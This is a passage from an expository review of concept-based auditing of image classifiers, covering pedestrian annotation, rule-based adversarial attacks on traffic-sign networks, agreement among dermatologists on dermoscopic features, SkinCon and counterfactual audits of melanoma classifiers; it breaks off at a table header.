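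"Wheelchair" was among the terms that remained, although four of the five image datasets the researchers examined had no wheelchairs. They added 608 images of wheelchair users to a detector's training data and tested it on 106 new ones. The detector had already found most of the wheelchair users before the change, with a recall of 0.87. Adding the images raised recall to 0.94 and precision from 0.15 to 0.76. Some of the gain in precision may come from the detector learning how the researchers labelled the images, with a single box around the person and the chair together.

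In a stricter follow-up study, *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) also extracted descriptions from existing pictures of people. They added 2,797 images showing things that one pedestrian dataset lacked, and a detector's average precision on test images rose from 0.38 to 0.60. Adding the same number of randomly chosen images raised it to 0.58, so almost all of the improvement came from having more images rather than from choosing images that showed what was missing.

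The extracted descriptions also include "pedestrian riding motorcycle" and "pedestrian has-a motorist". A team can use lists like these to find cases it has forgotten. But the lists record what appears near pedestrians in texts and pictures, so someone still has to decide who counts as a pedestrian.

### Annotation instructions as specifications

In practice, much of that decision falls to whoever writes the instructions for labelling the training images. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research organisations about how this works in automated driving. One unresolved question was whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. If the instructions exclude construction workers, a network can miss every one of them and still score perfectly on the test data.

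The companies' procedures include versioned written guidelines and checks of how well annotators agree, but several participants described a less orderly process. One called defining annotation requirements "mostly an ad hoc process". Teams often find a gap only after labelling has begun, then change the rule and send finished batches back. One participant's team could not trace which version of the instructions had caused which problem. An auditor who uses such a dataset may apply two definitions of "pedestrian" at once.

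Even a simple instruction can produce inconsistent labels. One participant said annotators interpret "mark only visible parts" differently, and RIVAL10's workers received a similar instruction. Longer guidelines don't necessarily help, because they become harder to follow as they cover more exceptions. Low pay and time pressure make the problem worse. Participants reported that the work pays too little to attract domain experts, that annotators skip difficult cases to meet quotas, and that one team cut its manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%.

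Earlier interview studies found similar problems. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports that practitioners struggle to write requirements in advance and often rely on example scenarios and descriptions of expected driving conditions. According to *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), the industry focuses too much on the precision and quantity of annotations and too little on their consistency. All of this evidence is testimony from practitioners, so it shows which problems they notice but not how much each one harms a network. It still gives reason to doubt that a pedestrian dataset is a neutral record of who was in the street.

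### Searching for inputs that break a rule

For traffic signs, the researchers could write the rules themselves and generate many of the labelled images. Dankworth and colleagues use a test they call a concept-based property attack, which makes small changes to an image until the network's output and the detected concepts together break a rule. An ordinary adversarial attack makes such changes until the network gives the wrong class.

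They first add concept detectors to a trained network without changing it. Each detector is a linear classifier on the activations of a hidden layer, much like the classifier behind a CAV. Real octagonal signs also say "STOP", so a detector trained only on real signs to recognise one of these features could learn the other instead. The researchers therefore generated 7,227 small images that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign. The program that draws the images also labels them, which avoids disagreement between annotators.

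The next step turns a rule into a number that the attack can lower. Detectors and classifier both give scores between 0 and 1, and fuzzy logic extends "and", "or" and "not" to such scores. In the version used here, "and" takes the smaller score, "or" takes the larger and "not" subtracts from 1. If "A implies B" means "not A, or B", the truth of the first stop-sign rule is

$$\max\bigl(1 - \min(r, o),\; s\bigr)$$

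where $r$, $o$ and $s$ are the scores for red, octagonal and stop sign. With $r = 0.9$, $o = 0.8$ and $s = 0.95$, the rule has a truth of 0.95. If the attack lowers $s$ to 0.1 and leaves the concepts alone, the truth falls to 0.2.

The necessary condition is $\max(o, 1 - s)$, which is 0.8 for the same image. The attack can succeed by lowering $o$ to 0.1 while the network still classifies the image as a stop sign. This would count as a failure for an ordinary attack because the class has not changed. The method is attractive mainly because it can find such cases, which might show that a network recognises stop signs without using their shape.

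The researchers search for the changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly adjusts all the pixels in the direction that lowers the score most, within a fixed limit. They chose the limit, 0.3, on the handwritten digits and kept it for the traffic signs. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is a large change for a colour photograph. The attack could then turn a dull red with red, green and blue values of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) into the grey (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The sign would no longer be red, so a detector would be right to stop reporting red.

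### Comparison with ordinary adversarial retraining

Dankworth and colleagues then retrained the networks on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a common way of making them more robust. They used two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs), and five network designs with five training runs each. The table shows the traffic-sign results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect classifier. "Attacked" means images altered by an ordinary PGD attack.

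| Network | Clean images, PGD retraining | Clean images, rule-attack retraining | Attacked images, PGD retraining | Attacked images, rule-attack retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.973 | 0.975 | 0.906 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.935 | 0.788 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.907 | 0.927 | 0.667 | 0.664 |
| VGG-16 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Vision transformer | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.866 | 0.689 |

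Retraining with the rule attack and retraining with PGD give nearly equal results on clean images. On attacked images, networks retrained with the rule attack do far better than those with no retraining, none of which scores above 0.12, but three of the five still do clearly worse than with PGD retraining. This comparison favours PGD because the PGD-retrained networks had trained on the same kind of attack used in the test. On the digits, clean-image results are also nearly equal, except that some VGG-16 runs with the rule attack failed to train, which lowered VGG-16's average to 0.913, compared with 0.986 with PGD.

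The test of bias correction is more relevant to an audit. The researchers pasted a 5 × 5 pixel rectangle into the left side of every traffic-sign image, with a different colour for each class, so that a network could learn the colour and ignore the sign. They also included a control in which the attack changes images to satisfy the rules better instead of breaking them. These are the F1 scores on unattacked images:

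| Network | No retraining | PGD | Rule-breaking attack | Rule-satisfying control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |

Dankworth and colleagues describe the improvement over PGD on the larger models as significant. It is largest for ResNet-8, at 0.020, but that network's scores had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 between runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The vision transformer's gain of 0.013 looks more reliable, because its scores varied by less than 0.01.

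Both gains are tiny compared with the improvement from retraining of any kind. The transformer rose from 0.132 to 0.925 even with the control, which pushes the images in the wrong direction, so the expert rules account for a point or two at most. The table also omits further training on clean images alone, which might have removed much of the bias. A small rectangle in a fixed place is an easy shortcut to remove, and the researchers leave open whether the result would hold for more realistic shortcuts.

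### A broken rule or a broken detector

When an attack breaks a rule, either the network or a concept detector may be at fault. On held-out generated images, the detectors recognised shapes and colours almost perfectly, with an F1 of at least 0.988 for "octagonal" in every network. They were much less accurate on symbols, which appear in six of the eight traffic-sign rules. F1 for the word "STOP" ranged from 0.90 in VGG-16 down to 0.20 in the vision transformer, and F1 for the number 50 was at best 0.54.

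The attack results suggest that the detectors are often the weaker part. On images altered to break the eight rules, the original LeNet-5 satisfied only 21.2% of the rules, so an average image broke 6.3. The network predicts one class per image, so at most one rule can break because the network predicted a sign whose concepts were missing. The other five or more must have broken because the detectors detected all the concepts of a sign that the network didn't predict. A photograph of a single sign doesn't contain the concepts of five different signs, even allowing for the faulty no-entry rule, so most of these violations come from false detections. For VGG-16, the attack broke only about one rule per image, and either the network or the detectors could be responsible.

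Retraining causes another problem because it changes the network's activations but not the detectors. After VGG-16 was retrained with the rule attack, the F1 of its "STOP" detector fell from 0.90 to 0.02, and that of its "octagonal" detector fell from 1.00 to 0.64. Yet the share of rules satisfied on ordinary traffic-sign images rose from 91.0% to 95.6%.

A short calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose the detectors never report a complete set of concepts. A correctly classified image then breaks one rule if it shows one of the eight listed signs, and none otherwise. Those signs make up roughly 35% of the benchmark, so the share of satisfied rules would be

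$$1 - \frac{0.35}{8} \approx 0.956$$

The retrained VGG-16 reached this figure. An auditor who saw only the compliance figure could not rule out that the detectors had stopped working on photographs, though the match doesn't prove that they had. Dankworth and colleagues warn that a rule can score perfectly when its concepts are never detected, so they do not use compliance as their main measure.

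A regulation can establish whether the stop-sign rule is correct, at least in one country, but testing whether a score called "octagonal" responds to octagons requires labelled images and, after retraining, new detectors as well. A program can draw the images of octagons. To check the rule about a pedestrian's arms and legs, somebody would have to label photographs of people, and would first need instructions on what to do when a coat hides the arms.

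## Skin disease: vocabularies drawn up by dermatologists

Dermatologists learn a shared vocabulary during training and use it to describe patients to one another. An "ulcerated erythematous nodule", for example, is a red lump with broken skin. Dermatologists therefore need less instruction than carmakers' annotators, who have to be told what counts as a pedestrian. If expert-elicited concepts work anywhere, they should work in dermatology, although two dermatologists may still disagree about whether a word applies to a particular picture.

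### Seven signs and their points

Melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer that can look like an ordinary mole. Doctors often examine suspicious moles by dermoscopy, which uses a lighted magnifying lens to show structures below the surface. In 1998, Giuseppe Argenziano and colleagues published a checklist of seven such structures. They include an atypical pigment network (an uneven grid of brown lines), a blue-whitish veil (a blurred blue area under a whitish haze), and regression structures (white, scar-like or grey-blue areas where part of the lesion has faded).

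The checklist's criteria were chosen partly by judgement. *7-Point Checklist*, an online tutorial, traces them to terms from a 1990 consensus meeting. Eight of those terms, including "prominent", "wide" and "delicate", described the pigment network, and the checklist replaces them with the single criterion "atypical pigment network". The checklist also omits hypopigmented areas, which the tutorial marks as not significant.

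The developers derived the points from labelled images. They scored the seven criteria on 342 lesions whose diagnosis pathologists had confirmed. They used 57 melanomas and 139 atypical benign lesions to calculate an odds ratio for each criterion, which is the odds of melanoma when the criterion is present divided by the odds when it is absent. According to dermoscopedia's *Seven Point Checklist*, criteria with a ratio above 5 received two points and those with a lower ratio received one. A total of three points or more suggests melanoma. This rule correctly identified 95% of melanomas and 75% of the benign lesions.

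The criteria are expert-elicited, but the weights are annotation-derived. A threshold turned frequencies in a set of images into a rule, much as the 70% threshold did for RIVAL10. The weights still depend on which lesions the developers had, but they have a firmer basis than RIVAL10's predicates because a pathologist's diagnosis doesn't depend on how anyone labelled the picture.

In a later study, *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (Argenziano, Soyer and colleagues, 2003), 40 experienced dermoscopists examined images of 108 lesions over the internet. The odds ratios below come from the 85 lesions that most of the dermoscopists classified as melanocytic, the group that includes moles and melanomas.

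| Criterion | Points in 1998 | Odds ratio in 2003 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 2 | 9.0 (4.9–16.3) |
| Blue-whitish veil | 2 | 2.9 (1.7–5.0) |
| Atypical vascular pattern | 2 | 1.5 (0.6–3.7) |
| Irregular streaks | 1 | 6.1 (3.7–9.8) |
| Irregular pigmentation (blotches) | 1 | 4.0 (2.7–5.7) |
| Irregular dots or globules | 1 | 5.2 (3.0–8.8) |
| Regression structures | 1 | 5.7 (3.0–10.6) |

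Applying the 1998 rule to the 2003 ratios would change the points for five of the seven criteria. The veil and the vascular pattern would each lose one point, while streaks, dots and regression would each gain one. A lesion with irregular streaks and regression structures scores 2 on the original checklist, below the threshold, but would score 4 with the new points. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since the intervals are wide and blood vessels were rarely visible in the 2003 images.

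An auditor can't assume it is valid to require that the veil raise the melanoma score more than streaks do, because this property follows from the 1998 points but conflicts with the 2003 ratios. The weaker property that each should raise the score is much safer.

dermoscopedia also describes a simplified checklist on which a single criterion is enough to suspect melanoma. Its reported sensitivity is 85–93% and its specificity 45–48%. Given the same readings of the same lesions, a lower threshold can only catch more melanomas, never fewer. The drop from 95% must therefore come from different lesions or different readers.

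### How far experts agree on a sign

Derm7pt is a public dataset with expert labels for the seven criteria. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used it as training data for an audit. The usefulness of such labels depends on whether another expert would have given the same ones.

Two people can agree often by luck, so most studies report kappa, which corrects for this:

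$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each rater marked as many images as they actually did but chose them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermoscopists examined 200 images. The table compares their kappas with those of the 40 experts in 2003. The middle column shows how well the 2003 experts agreed with their own earlier assessments when they re-examined 20 of the lesions.

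| Criterion | Between experts, 2003 | Same expert twice, 2003 | Between observers, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Atypical or irregular vessels | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Irregular streaks | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Irregular blotches | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Irregular dots or globules | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Regression structures | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

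Agreement between different people was always below 0.5. The experts were clearly more consistent with themselves, although this varied a lot between individuals (from 0.06 to 1.00 for vessels). This suggests that each expert has a fairly stable idea of "irregular", but that the ideas differ. If one expert labels a whole dataset, the labels may be consistent enough for a network to learn them well, but they will still reflect one person's version of the concept.

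The 2003 experts agreed more on the diagnosis than on most of the reasons for it. Kappa for the diagnosis was 0.47 with the checklist and 0.55 with pattern analysis, in which the doctor judges the lesion as a whole.

Agreement was often lower in a larger and more mixed group. Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues (2016), in *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma*, analysed the answers of 130 volunteers, 73 of them dermatologists, on 477 lesions. The intraclass correlation, which can be read much like kappa, was 0.34 for the veil, 0.26 for atypical vessels, 0.21 for atypical network and 0.11 for regression. Agreement was higher for overall architectural disorder, at 0.43, and when marked this feature was also strongly associated with melanoma, with an odds ratio of 6.6. An auditor might get more reliable labels from such an overall judgement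 than from individual structures, but it would explain less specifically what a network had found.

### Textbook examples, and a failure of kappa

To find out whether these images were just difficult, Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features* (2024), asked leading experts for model examples of 31 features. They then showed 248 of these examples to 20 experts, five per image. Agreement on the feature an image was meant to show was excellent for only eight of the 31, including the blue-whitish veil, at 80%.

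For the veil, however, kappa was −0.11, which would mean that the experts did worse than chance. For peppering, a pattern of fine grey dots, they agreed 92% of the time and kappa was −0.04. An invented case reproduces the peppering figures. Five experts look at ten images that all show peppering, and on two of the images one expert misses it. They have marked it 48 times out of 50, and 92 of the 100 pairs of judgements agree. Kappa's chance agreement is $0.96^2 + 0.04^2 \approx 0.923$, so

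$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.92 - 0.923}{1 - 0.923} \approx -0.04$$

The experts were almost unanimous, but their agreement is no better than chance when measured by kappa, because nearly every image showed the feature. Liopyris and colleagues therefore relied on Gwet's AC, in which chance agreement is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of "present" marks. In the invented case, chance agreement is about 0.077 and AC is 0.91, the same AC as in the study.

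AC suits this set of images, but the test was lenient because it mostly measured whether experts recognise a clear example, and much less whether they agree that a feature is absent.

Merging similar features raised agreement. AC was 0.78 for irregular globules and −0.03 for regular ones, but 0.90 for globules of any kind. However, merging also removes the distinction doctors need, because irregular globules suggest melanoma and regular ones suggest a harmless mole. Experts often gave the same spots opposite labels. When one marked irregular globules and another marked regular globules in the same image, the marked areas overlapped by about 72%.

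For *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* (2023), Kentley, Weber and colleagues gave the same 248 images to users of a medical labelling app, with the features merged into broad groups. The median kappa for vessels was 0.80 in the crowd and 0.79 among dermatologists using the same app. For globules it was 0.39 and 0.52. Agreement was higher for vessels than for globules in both groups, so part of the difficulty seems to come from the concept itself. The "untrained" crowd is not comparable to RIVAL10's workers, though, because half of those who gave their occupation were doctors or medical students, and Kentley and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 83% on images where the experts had largely agreed.

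The dermatoscope also affects how clearly structures appear. In *Optical performance of handheld dermatoscopes in visualizing polarization-dependent structures*, 20 raters judged how visible structures were in 61 lesions, each photographed with several devices. The estimated chance of a high visibility rating was 60.5% with the best device and 13.9% with the worst. A label of "absent" may sometimes mean only that the device did not capture the structure.

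### SkinCon: 48 terms, mostly from one labeller

The seven-point checklist covers one disease and requires a dermatoscope. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) instead lists 48 concepts, including plaque, scale, ulcer and erythema (redness), for describing ordinary photographs of many skin diseases. Two dermatologists, with five and six years of experience, wrote the list before they reviewed the images. They consulted a standard textbook and looked for terms that describe the most common shapes, colours and textures. Both had to approve every term.

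Because the list came first, the photographs could not bias it towards whatever was common in them. But it contains only what dermatologists look for on a patient, so it has no terms for things such as a ruler, an ink mark or a camera's colour cast.

One dermatologist then labelled 3,230 photographs from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection taken from online atlases, and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a Stanford dataset with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The labeller had no detailed definitions, since dermatologists learn the terms in training. Some terms are still hard to apply to a photograph. For example, macules and patches are both flat and differ only in whether they are more than 1 cm wide, which a photograph without a scale does not show. Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the labels noisy.

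They checked the labels in two ways. First, a board-certified dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 concepts marked on them (97.6%). This reviewer saw the existing labels, which makes it easier to agree with them, and ticked the ones that seemed right, so the check could find wrongly marked concepts but not missed ones.

The second check was stricter. Two other dermatologists labelled 956 images independently, and their labels agreed with SkinCon's 94% of the time.

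### Why 94% may mean little

Take "bulla", a large blister, which SkinCon marks on 64 of the 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images, or 2%. Suppose two raters never look at the pictures and each mark a random 2% of them. They agree whenever both mark an image or neither does:

$$0.02^2 + 0.98^2 = 0.9608$$

The two raters agree on 96% of the images. Each has marked about 65 images, but on average only one or two are marked by both. Kappa correctly gives them 0. Gwet's AC, which worked well for peppering, gives them 0.96, because its estimate of chance agreement is very low when a concept is rare. The share of one rater's positive marks that the other repeats, which here is 2%, would be more informative.

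The same calculation applies to the whole list. SkinCon marks about three of the 48 concepts on a typical image, so most labels are "absent". Two raters who ticked each concept at random, at its actual frequency in the Fitzpatrick17k images, would agree on about 92% of all image-concept pairs, and the reported agreement for those images is also 92%.

The trained dermatologists probably did better than chance, and the published 94% may count agreement in some other way. But Daneshjou and colleagues do not report kappa or agreement for each concept, so that figure gives little reason to trust any particular label.

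Rarity also limits the usable vocabulary. Only 22 of the 48 concepts chosen by two dermatologists appear in at least 50 of the Fitzpatrick17k images, the number at which the accuracy of SkinCon's CAVs stopped improving. Burrows, the tracks that scabies mites leave in the skin, appear in five images, and wheals, the raised patches of hives, in 21. Which concepts an audit could use therefore depended on how often conditions appeared in online atlases.

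### What SkinCon found in DeepDerm

Daneshjou and colleagues used those 22 concepts to examine DeepDerm, a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. They tested it on DDI because DeepDerm's training data overlaps with Fitzpatrick17k.

To explain a mistake, they took the network's activations $f(x)$ for a misclassified image and added a mixture of concept vectors:

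$$f(x) + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the CAV for concept $i$. An algorithm searches for small weights $w_i$ that make the network give the right answer. For one cancer that DeepDerm had classified as benign, the largest positive weights were for telangiectasia (visible small blood vessels), ulceration and friability (tissue that looks likely to bleed). All three occur in skin cancer, so the explanation makes clinical sense.

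This explanation shows only that DeepDerm would have been more likely to recognise this cancer if it had looked more like a typical one. It doesn't show why the network missed the signs that were there, and the method can describe causes only in terms of the 22 concepts. Even if the cause was lighting or skin texture, some mixture of medical terms would still have flipped the network's answer. A second audit of DeepDerm avoided this limit by letting dermatologists name any change they saw in altered images.

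In their other experiment, Daneshjou and colleagues turned DeepDerm into a concept bottleneck model by replacing its last layer with one that takes only the 22 concept scores as input. They trained this layer on Fitzpatrick17k images without concept labels. The table gives the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) for all of DDI and for three groups of skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale.

| Test images | Number | DeepDerm | With 22 concepts |
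|---|---|---|---|
| All of DDI | 656 | 0.595 | 0.639 |
| Light skin (types I–II) | 208 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Medium skin (III–IV) | 241 | 0.632 | 0.727 |
| Dark skin (V–VI) | 207 | 0.528 | 0.542 |

The concept version did at least about as well in every group, and Daneshjou and colleagues conclude that the concepts can recover or exceed the original performance. But the original performance was poor, and on dark skin both versions were close to guessing. The new layer was also trained on data from a different source. The comparison does not include DeepDerm with its ordinary last layer retrained on the same images, which would have shown whether the improvement came from the concepts or the new data. The published errors of 0.001 to 0.002 measure only variation between five training runs. With roughly 200 images per group, the uncertainty from the choice of images must be much larger.

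The weights of the new layer were mostly what a dermatologist would expect. Ulcer (1.19), telangiectasia (1.02) and black (0.75) counted most towards "malignant", while patch (−0.96) and pustule (−0.84) counted most towards "benign". Surprisingly, scar (−0.71) also counted towards "benign". Most scars are harmless, but a skin cancer can return next to the scar from an earlier operation, and some rarer cancers look like scars. Daneshjou and colleagues suggest that their data contained few such cases.

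This is a useful warning for anyone deploying the concept version, particularly in a clinic that treats people who have had skin cancer. It is weaker evidence about DeepDerm, because the weight belongs to the replacement layer, which learned it from Fitzpatrick17k. DDI could hardly have revealed any harm, since only four of its images are labelled "scar". Telangiectasia, the second most important sign of malignancy, is marked on only five, so almost all the variation in its score across the test set must come from images where the dermatologist marked none.

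### Redness on dark skin

Even perfect agreement would not show that labels are correct, because two experts can miss the same thing. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, where it often looks violet or dusky. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) checked whether this affects SkinCon. They removed near-duplicates, which left 2,217 of the 3,230 Fitzpatrick17k images, and compared dark and light skin within the same disease.

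The odds that an image had SkinCon's erythema label were 0.17 times as high for dark skin as for light skin. If 60% of the light-skin images of a disease had the label, about 20% of the dark-skin images would. For brown pigmentation, the odds were 6.2 times as high on dark skin as on light skin, and for white they were 4.5 times as high. The odds for papule and scale, which do not depend on colour, did not clearly differ between dark and light skin.

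The pigment difference may be partly real, because inflammation more often leaves dark marks on darker skin. For erythema, Li and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the labeller could not see it. They tried to confirm this with SkinCAP, a set of captions that dermatologists checked. If the SkinCon labeller had missed more redness on dark skin, the captions of images without the erythema label should mention redness more often for dark skin than for light skin. The rate was about 30% for both. But the dermatologists saw the same photographs and could have missed the same redness.

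The captions mention redness in 188 (about 30%) of the 643 images that SkinCon labels as free of erythema. This rate of disagreement is important because erythema is SkinCon's most common concept and one of the simplest, and dermatologists were involved in both sources.

Li and colleagues then trained a concept embedding model on SkinCon's labels. The model was not given the patients' skin tone, but its odds ratio for erythema on new images was 0.25, so it had learned most of the pattern. They also tested whether three automatic methods for finding wrong labels would pick out the 188 disputed images. The methods had AUCs of 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, while a baseline that used only how often SkinCon marks erythema for the disease in the image reached 0.72. All three methods rely on a model trained on the suspect labels, and such a model tends to reproduce a systematic omission. As with CUB's species-level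 labels, it would also score well when checked against the same labels.

### Newer datasets

More images of dark skin would help, and recent datasets provide them. DermaCon-IN applies nearly the same concepts as SkinCon to 5,450 photographs from outpatient clinics in South India, and experts made or checked the labels by hand. According to *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026), 2,227 of the photographs show infections and 831 show disorders of pigmentation. PASSION covers skin conditions in sub-Saharan Africa and now has two expert-written captions per case.

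Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology*, merged SkinCon, DermaCon-IN, PASSION and MM-Skin into SkinLex, a collection of 20,411 records. All the records use SkinCon's 48 concepts. Experts considered the concepts directly for SkinCon and DermaCon-IN, but for PASSION and MM-Skin, which supply more than half of the records, a language model extracted them from text written by experts.

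A caption is a poor substitute for a checklist, because its writer mentions only what seems notable. If the writer doesn't mention scale, the extracted label is "absent", even if the skin was scaly. Wermelinger and colleagues acknowledge this and say that people still need to check the extracted labels.

In the merged data, some concepts also come mostly from one source. PASSION provides 92.4% of the cases of excoriation (scratch marks), and MM-Skin provides 96.7% of the cases labelled "blue". A CAV for excoriation trained on the merged data could learn to recognise PASSION's photographs instead of scratches. An auditor can reduce this risk by taking the images with and without a concept from the same source. MM-Skin also includes microscope slides, on which "blue" may describe a stain rather than the skin.

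Wermelinger and colleagues used the collection to test how well labels for the 48 concepts predict disease when no network has to detect the concepts. Using only the labels, their best model sorted cases into nine broad disease groups with an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for a model that used image features. Even a label-based model deliberately overfitted to the validation cases reached only 0.94, because patients with different diseases can have identical labels. Shape labels alone gave an AUC of 0.71, and colour labels alone gave 0.69.

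They could also remove 18 of the 48 concepts without a significant loss of AUC, or eight without a significant loss on a measure more sensitive to rare diseases. They suggest that shorter lists could save annotation work. That may be true for a model that makes diagnoses, but shortening an audit list this way is risky. When two concepts usually occur together, one is redundant for predicting the disease, but an auditor may need both to find out which one the classifier responds to.

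## Five melanoma classifiers: dermatologists naming what changed

The SkinCon dermatologists wrote their list before they reviewed the images, so an audit that uses it can't reveal an influence they left out, such as a camera's colour cast. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues reversed the order. They altered images until a classifier's output changed, then asked two dermatologists to describe the differences. The journal version appeared that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives a fuller account of the limits.

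### The five classifiers

One of the five classifiers is DeepDerm, which the SkinCon team also examined. It is a copy of a classifier that became famous for performing as well as dermatologists, and it was trained on the same data. ModelDerm 2018 is an academic classifier, and a later version has European approval. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) are smartphone apps for the public. SIIM-ISIC imitates the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition but uses three networks instead of 90.

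The method has to compute how each pixel affects the output, so it needs access to the network. The researchers extracted the apps' networks from the installation files, but they had to exclude some other well-known systems whose developers declined to share theirs.

The task was to tell melanomas from harmless look-alikes such as moles. After filtering, the researchers had 20,260 dermoscopic images from ISIC, a public archive, and 889 ordinary photographs from Fitzpatrick17k. They also tested the classifiers on 282 photographs from DDI, the only one of the three collections known not to overlap with any classifier's training data. None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on DDI.

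### Two versions of the same mole

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, which takes a real image and a target score and returns an altered image. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{real}} + 3L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{target}}$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is small when the classifier gives the altered image the target score. $L_{\text{real}}$ is small when a third network cannot distinguish the altered image from a real one. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is small when the generator can turn the altered image back into the original, which discourages needless changes.

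The generator then made two versions of each image, one aimed at a melanoma score of 0.05 and the other at 0.95. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other instead of with the original. If a generator slightly blurs everything it produces, both versions are blurred, so the dermatologists don't record blur as a difference. Each combination of the five classifiers and two image collections required its own generator, and each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train.

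The researchers chose the factor of 3 by eye, lowering it from the original method's 100 until they could see the changes. This setting therefore partly determined how much the dermatologists had to describe.

A generator may also change things that the classifier ignores. The original method trained the generator to make altered images resemble real images with the same prediction, so it could add any feature that was common among those real images. DeGrave and colleagues removed this objective. To test the change, they trained a classifier on images without dots, then trained both kinds of generator on images in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. The original kind altered the dot even though the classifier could not have learned it, while the new kind left it unchanged.

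They infer that every difference between the two versions matters to the classifier, but one red dot is not enough to establish this. A dot in the corner is unrelated to the rest of the picture. A darker mole may look realistic only if the skin around it changes too, so the generator, which has to keep the picture realistic, may change the skin even if the classifier ignores it.

### Screening and blinding

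The researchers kept a pair only if the classifier put the two versions on opposite sides of its threshold and neither dermatologist rejected them for visible artefacts. Each original image had to pass for all five classifiers. This left 92 photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to keep the numbers similar. The five-classifier rule makes comparisons between classifiers fairer, but it favours images that all five generators could alter convincingly, and those images may not be typical.

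The 192 images and five classifiers gave 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take each dermatologist about 24 hours, which is modest compared with labelling a dataset.

Neither dermatologist knew which classifier a pair came from or which version it rated as malignant. They first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded each difference and which image showed more of it. This order may have influenced their answers, since someone who has just decided that the left image is a melanoma may look for differences that support that choice. Both dermatologists belonged to the research team, and one of them, Roxana Daneshjou, also led the SkinCon study.

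### How open was the list?

For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped these answers into a menu, where "more skin lines", for example, became "prominence of skin grooves". For the remaining pairs, the dermatologists could choose from the menu or type something new.

So only about a tenth of the work was fully open. People given a list of options tend to choose from it, so a difference that nobody named in the first 100 pairs probably had less chance of being named later. The form also had separate headings for the lesion, the background and anything else, to remind the dermatologists to check each. This was sensible, but it means they were partly prompted to look at the background.

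The resulting list is very different from a textbook one. The thesis lists 45 attributes for the dermoscopic images, 16 of them outside the lesion, and 67 for the photographs, 31 of them outside the lesion. The attributes include blurriness, reflections, "cooler color temperature" and "removal of anatomical features".

Free-text answers are hard to standardize. One background attribute appears twice in the second list with slightly different punctuation. The wording also changed between publications. The 2023 paper attributes one of Scanoma's errors partly to a lack of "skin grooves or reticulation" on the surrounding skin, while the thesis mentions only reticulation, a net-like pattern. DeGrave acknowledges that other experts might have grouped the answers differently.

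### What the dermatologists noticed

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. It usually went with a higher melanoma score, as a doctor would expect. The exception was ModelDerm, which gave darker lesions lower scores on dermoscopic images, a type it had never trained on. Rahman and colleagues later found that changing a generator's pigmentation setting also raised the melanoma scores of newer classifiers.

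Several other differences match what dermatologists look for. More colours were typically associated with a "malignant" prediction for all five classifiers. An atypical pigment network was also associated with that prediction for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images, and the blue-whitish veil was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC.

But every classifier's ten most common attributes also included several outside the lesion. The table lists them, starting with the one noted most often.

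| Classifier | Dermoscopic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
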